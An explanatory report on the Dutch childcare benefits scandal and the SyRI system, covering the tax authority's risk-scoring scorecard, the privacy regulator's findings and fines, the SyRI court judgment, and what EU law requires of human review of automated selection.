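# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and SyRI: automated risk scoring and human oversight

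## The childcare benefits scandal and SyRI in outline

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare subsidies from parents on a large scale, treated many of them as fraudsters over small faults in their paperwork, and drove families into debt. The authority's Benefits Office (Belastingdienst/Toeslagen) granted, checked and reclaimed the subsidies. From 2013, the office used a self-learning model, called the risk classification model, to score applications for the risk of being incorrect.

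In the same years, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment was responsible for a different system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which linked data from many government bodies to flag people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020. SyRI did not pick out the parents in the childcare affair, and the judgment against it was not about childcare benefit. Accounts of the affair often merge the two systems, which were both Dutch, scored people for risk and became notorious at about the same time.

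The risk classification model was only one part of the affair. In selection, a score or an official picks a case for checking. In human review, an official assesses that case. In the decision, the authority pays the money, stops it or claims it back. A model can select cases while people and rules cause most of the harm afterwards, and officials can put a whole group of parents under suspicion without a model. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's report on the model, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all of the harm to it. The report also says that the Benefits Office suspended payments to parents whom the model had selected and then investigated them. On that account, the harm could start before any official had finished reviewing the file.

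### How a small fault became a large debt

The government introduced the childcare benefit scheme in 2005. The Benefits Office paid the benefit monthly in advance, based on parents' own estimates of their income and hours of care. After the year ended, it compared the estimates with the actual figures and settled the difference. For the lowest incomes, the benefit covered up to 96% of the cost, subject to a maximum hourly price, and parents paid the rest.

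Some repayment is normal under such a scheme, because a parent who earned more than expected has received too much and pays back the difference. The problem was a much harsher rule for parents with incomplete paperwork.

The gap could be a missing signature on the contract with the childcare provider, or a personal contribution that the parent had paid late or not quite in full. The Benefits Office held that parents who could not prove they had paid the whole cost had no right to any benefit for that year, even for care they had demonstrably paid for, so it reclaimed the whole year's advance.

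Under the rules, parents whose debt resulted from "deliberate intent or gross negligence" (*opzet/grove schuld*) could not get a payment plan suited to their means. Officials applied this label by default to debts above €3,000, using the size of the debt in place of evidence about the parent's intent. When a parent with the label asked to pay in affordable instalments, the request was refused and, according to Amnesty International, the full sum fell due immediately. The Benefits Office could also recover the money by withholding the family's other benefits, such as those for rent and health insurance.

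In a hypothetical example, a parent on a low income has childcare costs of €10,000 in a year. The benefit covers €9,600 and the parent owes the remaining €400, but can prove paying only €200 of it. The provable costs are therefore €9,800, which would justify a benefit of €9,408, so the overpayment is €192. Under full recovery, the parent must repay the whole €9,600, fifty times the overpayment. Because this debt is above €3,000, the parent is given the label and refused a payment plan. Even over two years, repayment would come to €400 a month. If the same fault affects three years of contracts, the family owes €28,800.

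Every step in this chain comes after a case has been selected for review. A risk score could affect whose papers an official checked, but it did not determine the penalty for a missing signature.

### How the affair came out

In 2013 Dutch media reported that gangs had registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses to collect benefits, and ministers came under heavy pressure to act against fraud. The tax authority set up a team (CAF) to pursue "facilitators", intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud for their clients. Its eleventh case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 the Benefits Office stopped the childcare benefit of the agency's customers as a group, without first establishing what each had done wrong.

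In CAF 11, the case that exposed the affair, officials suspected an agency and extended that suspicion to the parents who used it, rather than selecting parents by score. Those parents lacked human review in the sense of someone looking at each family's file with an open mind. Amnesty International reports that parents in the wider affair often got no answer when they asked which document was missing or which detail was false.

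In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against public bodies, published a report on CAF 11, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"). The report covered 232 families and described their treatment as disproportionately harsh. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the Benefits Office, had already written an internal memo saying that the office had acted wrongly towards the CAF 11 parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress.

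From 2018, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament showed that CAF 11 was not an isolated case. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019.

Parents who went to court had mostly lost. The highest court for benefit disputes, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, held for years that the law required all-or-nothing recovery and left the Benefits Office no room to soften it. Officials and ministers could therefore point to the court whenever someone called the practice unreasonable. On 23 October 2019 the Division ruled instead that the benefit should be in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and that the Benefits Office could weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming money. The statute had not changed, so the judges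 could have read it this way earlier. In a 2021 review of its own case law, the Division conceded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public in late 2020 and reported on 17 December. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in its treatment of the parents. The committee held the tax authority, ministers, parliament as lawmaker and the administrative courts responsible. On 15 January 2021 the government of Mark Rutte resigned over the report, two months before scheduled elections. Rutte won them and stayed on as prime minister.

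In February 2024, a second and wider parliamentary inquiry, into two decades of fraud policy and public services, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"). It blamed all three branches of the state. Ministers had built a hard fraud policy under political and media pressure and had not acted on warnings about its effects. Parliament had demanded toughness after each incident and passed laws with too little room for hardship cases. Judges had not protected citizens enough against the state. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again. These findings matter for oversight because ministers, parliament and the courts should have caught what reviewers inside the Benefits Office missed.

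### Redress and the number of victims

Parents could apply for redress until the end of 2023. By 31 December 2025 the redress organisation had received 69,577 applications and recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). A recognised parent gets at least €30,000. The underlying formula adds a quarter of the sum the parent lost, as material damages, and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. About 60% of recognised parents received only the minimum. The average was about €40,400, and 1,864 parents got more than €90,000.

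The parent in the illustration, with one bad year and ten years of trouble, would get €9,600 back, plus €2,400 and €10,000 in damages. The total of €22,000 is below the minimum, so the parent would receive the minimum instead, as would a parent with a much smaller loss. Recognition as a victim therefore brings a large payment by itself, almost regardless of how bad the case was.

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of €11.3 billion, according to the ministry's March 2026 answers to parliament, *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of that was the basic compensation described above. The rest includes debt relief, payments to children and former partners, damages beyond the basic sum, support from municipalities and an organisation that employed the equivalent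 of more than 2,300 full-time staff at the start of 2025. The same answers report that judges had ordered the redress organisation 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and that it had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases.

The remaining work is mostly settling claims for extra damage, such as lost income or a lost home. Parents had filed more than 20,000 of these by 1 June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July. The government wants to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. One of the two main routes runs through a private foundation, which was settling about 300 claims a month in September and would need to settle at least 675 a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt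 opnieuw in* (2026). By mid-October the government was expected to miss its target. Palmen said a year's delay would cost around €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The number of victims is now disputed. On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people who had worked closely on the assessments. As summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), NRC also found that senior officials and responsible politicians had ignored several internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims. At €30,000 or more each, compensation for these 20,000 parents comes to at least €600 million.

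Much of the argument is about letters between the authority and parents. In some files the authority could not show that it had written to the parent before cutting the benefit to nil, and assessors could count that against the authority. However, there are records of letters sent and received, which are relevant to whether parents had received a request and not answered it. The ministry at first did not expressly contradict NRC, but said that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. In the letter of 3 July, Palmen called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. The ministry did not register missing replies because they were never a separate ground for recognition, and one parent can qualify for several reasons at once. Palmen ruled out a new round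 of assessments and any repayment, because the state had promised recognised parents certainty and reassessment would cause unrest and delay.

Her argument is good against a precise figure of 20,000 but much weaker as a defence of the official figure. If the files cannot show how many parents the ministry wrongly recognised, they cannot show that the number is small. The ministry admits that it uses the same records when parents object, appeal or sue, so it does treat them as evidence in individual cases. In at least one such case, a court found that, on present knowledge, a family that received almost €700,000 had not been victims, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026), though one case cannot show how often the ministry wrongly recognised parents.

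A quick first check also missed 14,805 parents who were later found to be victims in the full assessment, and another 92 were recognised only after an objection.

On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one affected mother. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* that the Benefits Office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her for 2007 and 2011 to 2017, and that she twice lost her home. She later received nearly €200,000 in redress, all of which went to her debts. Her three children had received €8,000, €8,000 and €6,000 under a separate scheme, and the state argued that this was enough.

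Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* sets out the court's reasoning. The rules that the state broke towards the mother protect her as the applicant, not her children. But the state also has an unwritten duty of care, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges it to weigh a child's interests in its decisions. The office repeatedly reclaimed benefits and deducted the debts from new childcare benefit and other benefits until the family was in serious need, which the state could have foreseen. The court called the case exceptional and said that its ruling does not establish liability towards all children of victims. It has yet to set the damages, which will be hard because there are signs that other problems in the family also harmed the children. It urged both sides to settle.

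The figure of 43,753 counts successful applications under deliberately generous rules, so it is a poor measure of how many people the affair harmed. If NRC's sources are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were rightly recognised. But the figure also leaves out parents who never applied, and all children and former partners.

The total is an even worse measure of what the risk classification model did. Palmen's letter lists five criteria for finding that officials had been biased against a parent: they stopped the benefit without an individual assessment, asked for too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five concern how officials handled a case after it was selected. Parents flagged by the model and parents picked by hand could meet the same criterion, and the total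 does not separate them.

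## What the regulator found inside the tax authority's risk model

The file of the Dutch privacy regulator, the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), allows at least a rough count of the cases the model selected. The authority started an investigation after a tip-off in April 2017, inspected the Benefits Office's systems on site in 2019 and 2020, and demanded internal documents. Its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"), appeared in July 2020 and is the main source on how the risk classification model worked. The report deals only with nationality, so it leaves out much else about the model.

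### From application to payment

When a parent applied, the office's computer system calculated the benefit and produced a draft decision. Once a month, the system turned all waiting drafts into formal decisions and queued the advances for payment, without an official looking at them. Before each run, the office took out a small number of drafts for checking. The risk classification model was one of several ways it chose these drafts.

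The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard, a table listing a few dozen indicators and the points for each possible answer. The Data Protection Authority names only a few of the indicators: the distance between the home and the childcare, the number of children, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Every month the model scored all new applications and changes by adding up their points. The resulting risk score lay between 0 and 1, and was higher the more an application resembled the incorrect examples. According to the tax authority, an application could get a high score only if it scored points on several indicators.

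The regulator obtained eight scorecards, dating from March 2016 to April 2019. This suggests that the "self-learning" happened in separate rounds of training, with the scores fixed between rounds. On the card for May 2018, one answer to the citizenship question was worth 8 points and the other −1. The published excerpt shows only that line, so it is unclear how far the nine-point difference moved an application up the ranking.

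In November 2021 *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws reported that low income was another indicator that raised the risk score. This had some logic for an office worried about large overpayments, since the poorest parents received the highest benefit and mistakes in their applications cost more. It also directed checks towards the families who could least afford to repay the benefit in full.

### What the official saw

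According to staff, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials each month. An official could check the data without contacting the parent, phone the parent, send a letter asking for evidence, or invite the parent to a service desk. An official who was wholly or partly satisfied released the application for payment.

The official handling a case could not see which indicators had produced the score and, in the tax authority's own words, "does not know why the system selects a case". But the official could see the applicant's nationality, because a foreigner's right to benefits depends on lawful residence and the benefits system held the information. Until July 2019, ordinary reviewers could also look up the second nationality of Dutch citizens where the system still held it.

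A reviewer who opened a selected file knew the applicant's nationality but not whether it had contributed to the selection. A reviewer who treated foreign nationality as another reason for doubt would have counted the same fact twice without noticing. Nobody has measured how often that happened. Reviewers had the authority to approve applications, which is one part of meaningful oversight, but lacked the information needed to question the selection.

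Amnesty International writes that parents selected by the model had their benefits suspended. The tax authority gave the regulator a milder account, in which manual review could delay payment of the new amount by holding back the draft decision, often together with a request for documents. After approval, the parent received any arrears with the first payment. By this account, new applicants waited for their benefit to start and parents who had reported a change waited for the new amount, but selection did not automatically stop a benefit already being paid.

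The regulator's only evidence for this point is a written statement from the tax authority, which had misinformed the regulator before. Even a delay could do harm, because most parents cannot pay for childcare without the benefit. The speed of the review depended on how many staff were available. Still, Amnesty's wording is too strong as a description of what always happened after selection.

### How many applications the model selected

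The citizenship indicator was in the model from at least March 2016 until October 2018. Over 31 monthly runs, at 100 applications a run, the model selected 3,100 applications, from fewer parents if it selected some of them more than once. This figure includes Dutch citizens and foreigners whose other indicators would have put them in the top 100 anyway. Even if each application came from a different parent whom the redress organisation later recognised as a victim, these parents would make up only 7% of the 43,753 recognised parents.

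The figure of 100 checked applications a month comes from staff statements, and the regulator repeated it in its later fine decision. But according to a letter from the Benefits Office, officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, and then the highest scores below that. The two accounts agree only if no more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8, and the regulator doesn't report how many did. The tax authority also says the indicator dates from 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this because the authority kept no records of training before March 2016. The figure of 3,100 is therefore an estimate and could be too low.

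The model could have accused tens of thousands of parents only if the staff's figure of 100 applications a month is far too low. Even if the model had selected that many every month from January 2013 to the regulator's report in July 2020, the total would be only 9,100. To reach 20,000 during the documented life of the citizenship indicator, it would have had to select about 645 a month, more than six times the staff's figure. A high score was also not an accusation of fraud, because the model ranked applications by their risk of being incorrect, which includes honest mistakes.

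The scores had one other use. CAF, the team that pursued suspected organisers of fraud, sometimes asked for the risk scores of all the parents connected to a tip, to see whether many were high. The tax authority says CAF only added the scores to tips it already had and did not use them to choose cases. Even so, a cluster of high scores could deepen suspicion of parents who had never been in the monthly 100. There is no count of these parents.

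### Citizenship in the model, nationality in the searches

On nationality, the model used only whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. Anyone with a Dutch passport counted as Dutch, including a Turkish-Dutch parent, so the model could not have picked out people with dual nationality, although many accounts of the affair say it did. A German parent got the same points for nationality as someone with no right to be in the country.

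The government explained the origin of the nationality indicator in answers to parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). The immediate reasons were the fraud with Bulgarian registrations and a risk of errors in foreign students' applications for rent benefit, a benefit unrelated to childcare. The indicator's weight fell over the years, and by mid-2018 it was so low that the tax authority removed it. The government could not say how much nationality had helped to catch fraud, because nobody had recorded it.

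The risk model did not use records of dual nationality, but officials used them in searches they designed themselves. Until 2014 the population register recorded the second nationality of Dutch citizens, and the Benefits Office copied it into its own system. The office kept the old entries after the register stopped recording this information. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the office's system listed 1.4 million people with two nationalities. The office did not finish deleting the second nationality of Dutch citizens until June 2020.

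In July 2013 someone at the office ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot sudden increases. The employee concerned later deleted the queries, citing the GDPR, so the regulator could not establish how long the counts went on. One result survived in an employee's own files. In an email from early 2014, an employee discussed an overview of that year's applications by "ethnicity", to see whether anything looked odd. The tax authority said the writer had meant nationality.

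Officials also asked for nationality when they followed up a tip, for instance about a childminding agency. They requested a spreadsheet on the parents involved, with two columns for nationality, and from 2014 summarised the nationalities in an internal memo. They thought that a shared background among the parents might point to organised fraud. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 they ran 213 such queries, each covering from a few dozen to several hundred applicants.

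Nationality was a standard column in the template for these 213 searches, so it appeared in the results whether or not anyone had asked for it. The searches did not target particular nationalities. The regulator found no evidence that the column had ever helped an investigation. It also read the minutes of a year of case meetings and saw no sign that nationality had decided what officials did next. The misuse of data in these searches is well documented, but there is little evidence that it harmed individual parents.

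Two searches from 2014 are harder to excuse. In January, officials retrieved the data of every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including those who were also Dutch. The regulator counted 6,047 childcare benefit applicants among them in its investigation report and 6,074 in its fine decision, probably because digits were swapped in one of the two. The search was prompted by 120 to 150 income tax returns with false deductions for gifts, filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The employee involved told the regulator the suspicion was that someone was abusing Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were committing fraud. The office still widened the search from at most 150 people to more than 6,000, and the regulator never learned why. In their own memo, the officials found no clear link between nationality and abuse and thought location was a more likely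 explanation.

In February they did the same for all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014, because two citizen service numbers from an old fraud case had become active again. They rated 246 of them as risky and decided to send those applicants letters about the service desk.

The government told parliament that officials had prepared and analysed the nationality queries by hand. The most openly discriminatory selection in the file was therefore made by people.

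### The fine and the legal test behind it

In November 2021 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), applies tests of necessity and fairness.

A public body may use personal data for its public task only if the task requires it, the intrusion is proportionate to the aim, and no less intrusive method would achieve that aim. Nationality matters for childcare benefit because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model's indicator, which recorded only whether someone was Dutch, was a poor measure of that. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian parent with a valid residence permit both qualify, yet both got risk points for not being Dutch. The regulator described a better indicator, which would have recorded whether someone was Dutch,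 an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a non-EU citizen with a valid permit. Since the office could have used this indicator, the cruder one was unnecessary and therefore unlawful.

Discriminatory processing fails the fairness test. The regulator asked whether the two groups were comparable, whether the office treated them differently, whether one group was worse off as a result, and whether the difference lacked a reasonable and objective justification. For the citizenship indicator, the answer to all four questions was yes. A greater chance of a manual check counted as a disadvantage, so the regulator did not need to show that anyone had lost money. For the searches on Ghanaians and Bulgarians, it applied a stricter standard that required "very weighty reasons" to justify them, and found none.

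The regulator did not conclude that the office had racially discriminated, because it lacked proof that the office meant to distinguish by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that it would. Amnesty calls the model racial profiling, arguing that the use of the indicator shows a belief in a link between ethnicity and crime. The treatment of dual nationals is evidence against that reading of the design, because an indicator meant to find ethnic minorities would be unlikely to class most Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents as Dutch. Only statistics on who was selected can show whether the model still had unequal effects by origin.

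The regulator imposed a fine of €750,000, the top of its normal range, for keeping records of dual nationalities. It imposed €1 million each for the citizenship indicator and the fraud searches, which it moved up a category because both were discriminatory. The minister accepted the findings. According to the decision, the number of people affected was probably in the hundreds of thousands and possibly more than a million. This is higher than the estimate of 3,100 because it covers everyone whose data the office wrongly stored or scored, most of whom never had a manual check as a result.

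Part of the severity came from the tax authority's misleading statements to the regulator. On 18 July 2017, its director-general said that the Benefits Office held no data on Dutch applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks. The first statement was false and the second was at best incomplete. The office's own director corrected them only in April 2019, 21 months later. In the meantime, the model made another 14 monthly selections using the citizenship indicator, covering about 1,400 applications at 100 a month. The decision does not establish whether the director-general knew the truth, but it holds that the statements misled the regulator and delayed its work.

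The outside check on the model depended on the tax authority's own statements until the regulator asked for documents that the authority had sent to another watchdog, the National Ombudsman. He had begun his own inquiry into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. The regulator saw from the documents that the dual nationalities were still in the system, which contradicted what the tax authority had said.

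### Was the model a black box?

Amnesty objects to the model as a black box. Officials could not see the reasons for a score, parents could not get an explanation, and the algorithm could change how it worked without instructions from a programmer. Amnesty wants the government to stop using such systems to detect social security fraud, and to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions that affect people's rights.

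This is right for the people involved, because neither the parent nor the reviewing official could see how a file had been scored. It is less convincing as a description of the technology, because a scorecard is one of the most readable kinds of risk model. Once the regulator had the scorecards, it could see exactly which indicators counted and when citizenship stopped being one of them. The office could have given its reviewers a printout of the scorecard with every selected file but chose not to, and a ban on complicated algorithms would not have changed that choice.

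The government replied to Amnesty in August and September 2021, and Amnesty changed some of its conclusions after the first reply. In earlier answers to parliament, the government had fully accepted that using nationality in supervision was discriminatory. It maintained that citizenship was one factor among several and had never been decisive. That is probably true of most selections, but in a system that manually checks the top 100 applications, a factor that is not decisive on its own can still move an application from place 110 to place 90, and so from automatic payment to a manual check.

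### A blacklist and an older tool

In April 2022 the Data Protection Authority imposed a larger fine, €3.7 million, over the Fraud Signalling Facility (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, FSV), a blacklist on which the tax authority recorded signs of possible fraud. About 270,000 people were on it. The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, kept the information too long and secured it poorly. Much of the information was wrong or out of date. The blacklist put far more people under suspicion than the risk classification model, which selected 100 applications a month.

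The tax authority also had an older selection tool, the Risk Analysis Model (RAM), which ran from 1998 until May 2018. RAM combined data from 69 sources, and inspectors could use it to draw up lists of taxpayers. In its letter *Onderzoek naar RAM en de ‘met RAM vergelijkbare systemen’* (July 2025), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the processing was unlawful and in part discriminatory, and that the data were badly secured. The tax authority had also not reported the system to the regulator's predecessor or to its own privacy officer, although the law required it, so neither could step in. The regulator was most concerned that inspectors could select taxpayers by any criteria they wanted with nobody checking. It imposed no fine, partly because the violations were more than seven years old.

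The regulator estimated that inspectors made roughly 500,000 selections with RAM, of which investigators recovered only 1,170. Fourteen of those selected people by nationality: ten looked for Bulgarians, two for Romanians and two for Afghans and Albanians. In *Effecten RAM-spreadsheets met een selectie op nationaliteit en postcode* (2026), the tax authority (Belastingdienst) examined what had happened to the people on the resulting lists, and on 20 others that used postcodes. It looked for corrections to their income tax around the date of each list and checked whether there was a proper tax reason for looking at the return. It found one in nearly 100% of cases. It concluded that the lists had caused no demonstrable unjustified financial harm, but it could not rule out that they had violated people's rights.

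The tax authority's test is less reassuring than it sounds, because it would not detect unequal selection of returns for inspection. An inspector could have a proper reason to correct a doubtful deduction in a Bulgarian taxpayer's return, yet never check a Dutch neighbour's return with the same deduction, and this would still pass the test. The test also covers only the lists that survived.

The regulator then checked six comparable systems still in use at the tax authority and customs. None lets staff create their own risk selections, but one, Informatiesjabloon, lets them order large amounts of personal data on a group of people as a spreadsheet, much as Benefits Office staff did from 2013. The regulator found this unlawful and told the tax authority to phase the system out as soon as possible. It considered ordering an immediate stop but decided this would disrupt the tax authority's work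 too much.

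## The SyRI judgment and the law on human review

SyRI had two layers of human review. Analysts reviewed the computer's hits before any authority received them, and the authority then investigated before deciding. The state relied on this review in court but lost. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (5 February 2020), is the main public source on how SyRI worked, although the judges never saw the risk model.

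### From linked files to a risk report

Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and two national benefit agencies (UWV and SVB) could take part in SyRI. For each project, at least two of them had to form a partnership and ask the minister of social affairs to run it. Their request had to state the purpose, the data each would supply, and the indicators and risk model they wanted to use. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came mostly from the same bodies and the minister could ignore its advice.

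The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and civic integration. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside the list.

The partners sent their files to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau, which linked them and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. Its computer then compared the coded records with the risk model. Each indicator carried points, more for rarer circumstances, and a score above a fixed threshold could produce a "potential hit". The foundation turned the codes for these hits back into names, passed the data to the inspectorate and destroyed its own files within four weeks.

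Analysts at the inspectorate examined the named cases, checked for errors and decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister sent the partners a risk report for each of these. The ministry had to destroy the data on everyone else within four weeks of completing the analysis.

One of the state's examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder and healthcare benefit as a married person. One of those records is probably wrong, but the mismatch does not show which, or whether the person lied. An authority could not impose a sanction based on a risk report alone.

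A report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and public prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but they had to suspect this first. Residents in one Rotterdam project received a letter beforehand, which the law did not require. Otherwise people found out only if an investigation followed.

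### Where the government used SyRI

Dutch authorities had linked files in this way for years before SyRI had its own law. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared water consumption with registered living arrangements to check social assistance recipients in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, they used SyRI or its precursors in 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects.

From 2015 the ministry launched five SyRI projects under the new law: two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel, one in Haarlem and one called G.A.L.O.P. II. The state confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

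The projects seem to have yielded very little. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) cites a 2019 report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. The judgment contains no figures on how many people the projects flagged, investigated or cleared, so it cannot support even a rough count like the one possible for the childcare model.

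### Why the state lost

A coalition of civil society groups brought the case, and the trade union federation FNV joined it. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the interference has a proper basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

The court accepted that benefit fraud was a serious problem and that there was a pressing social need to act against it. It also agreed with the state that governments should use new technology to do so. The claimants objected that SyRI did not work, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the system was effective.

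The law failed the "fair balance" test, which weighs the public interest against the intrusion into people's lives. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, not a self-learning system. The judges accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but they could not verify the state's description of how it worked. People named in a risk report could not properly contest it either. The secrecy also made it impossible to see whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

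The other safeguards did not make up for this. Each partner judged whether its own data were necessary, but no independent party assessed the combined file beforehand. The state had carried out one privacy assessment before the GDPR applied and none for the individual projects. The inspectorate could take part in a project, sat on the steering group that advised on it, and made the final selection of risk cases.

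The state pointed to the analysts at the inspectorate, who had checked the hits for false positives and false negatives before a report went out. The claimants replied that removing obvious errors was not meaningful human intervention. The court held that the check was insufficient because how analysts made the final selection was not public, the people concerned were told nothing about it, and the Data Protection Authority exercised only general supervision afterwards.

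The judges had no evidence of whether the analysts were careful or simply followed the computer, so they made no finding on this point. The lack of evidence was the problem, because outsiders cannot tell a good human check from a bad one if they cannot examine it. The ruling therefore supports adding outside checking to the reviewer's information, authority and time in the definition of meaningful oversight.

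This reasoning applies to selection as well as to the final decision, because the court treated a risk report as a serious intrusion even if no investigation or sanction followed. The reasoning would apply less directly to the childcare model. SyRI could combine far more data from many more sources, and the court distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted profiles based on limited data and objective criteria. But parents had no more insight into the childcare model than people in the problem districts had into SyRI.

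### What the court left open

The court said that using risk profiles in government supervision does not in itself violate Article 8. It struck down the provisions on SyRI but left the general power to exchange data in place. It also refused to order the state to publish the models used in two projects or to destroy the data it had collected.

The court found a risk of discrimination but did not establish that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it had already found that the SyRI law breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

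In April 2020 the government told parliament that the state would not appeal. That decision ended SyRI, but it also meant no higher court reviewed the judgment's reasoning.

Appelman and colleagues welcomed the result but object that the court used GDPR principles to interpret the Convention, which belongs to a separate legal system, when it could have applied the GDPR directly. They also criticise the court for not deciding whether the SyRI law was clear enough to be a proper legal basis. In their view, this made secrecy look like a defect that the state could repair with enough safeguards.

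Their more important objection is that even full transparency would only allow people to ask whether the government may treat residents of poor districts as possible fraudsters in this way, without answering the question. The court dealt with discrimination mainly as something it could not check, so a future government could publish a crude model and argue that it had met the court's main objection. This criticism is fair, though the judges could hardly have assessed a model they were not allowed to see. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights* argues that the court accepted the "pressing social need" too readily, and notes that similar systems aimed at tax fraud by wealthier people had met fierce opposition and quickly disappeared.

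### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, for example where national law allows such decisions and contains suitable safeguards. Dutch law makes an exception for many government decisions, but not for those based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

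On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an authority to avoid this rule by having an official sign the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. It argued that the bank took the decision and that it only supplied information.

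The EU Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because Article 22 would apply only to the bank, which does not know how the agency calculated the score.

The ruling alarmed the Dutch government, because the tax authority and the benefits service use automated tools to decide which returns and applications an official will check. The state's lawyer concluded in March 2024 that such selection could probably count as automated decision-making, as Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) report in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*.

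The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, took a more lenient view in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It agreed that an automated choice to check someone can be a "decision", but said that Article 22 prohibits it only if the consequences are serious enough. The extra time and effort of a light, routine check normally do not meet that threshold, but a greater chance of serious consequences can, as can effects that last, recur or extend to other areas. The regulator thinks that automatically storing or sharing the result of a selection for other uses will readily count as a significant effect.

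An authority may therefore select cases automatically without a special law, provided that a person steps in before the selection has serious consequences. That person must understand how the selection process works and how it influences the eventual decision, and must do more than click "approve" on a file.

By that standard, the Benefits Office's review of childcare applications was not meaningful, because its officials did not know why the model had picked a case. Article 22 covered the selection only if it affected parents seriously enough. A delay in payment probably did so for parents who depended on the benefit, and the check could also lead to a demand that they repay the full benefit. The delay began before an official reviewed the case, so even a well-informed reviewer could not have prevented it.

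The GDPR applied only during the last months that the citizenship indicator was in use, although an older EU directive already contained a similar rule. The computer approved applications without an official's involvement if the model did not select them, but this would be lawful under the regulator's reasoning about tax returns, because the benefit rules, not the risk score, determine the amount.

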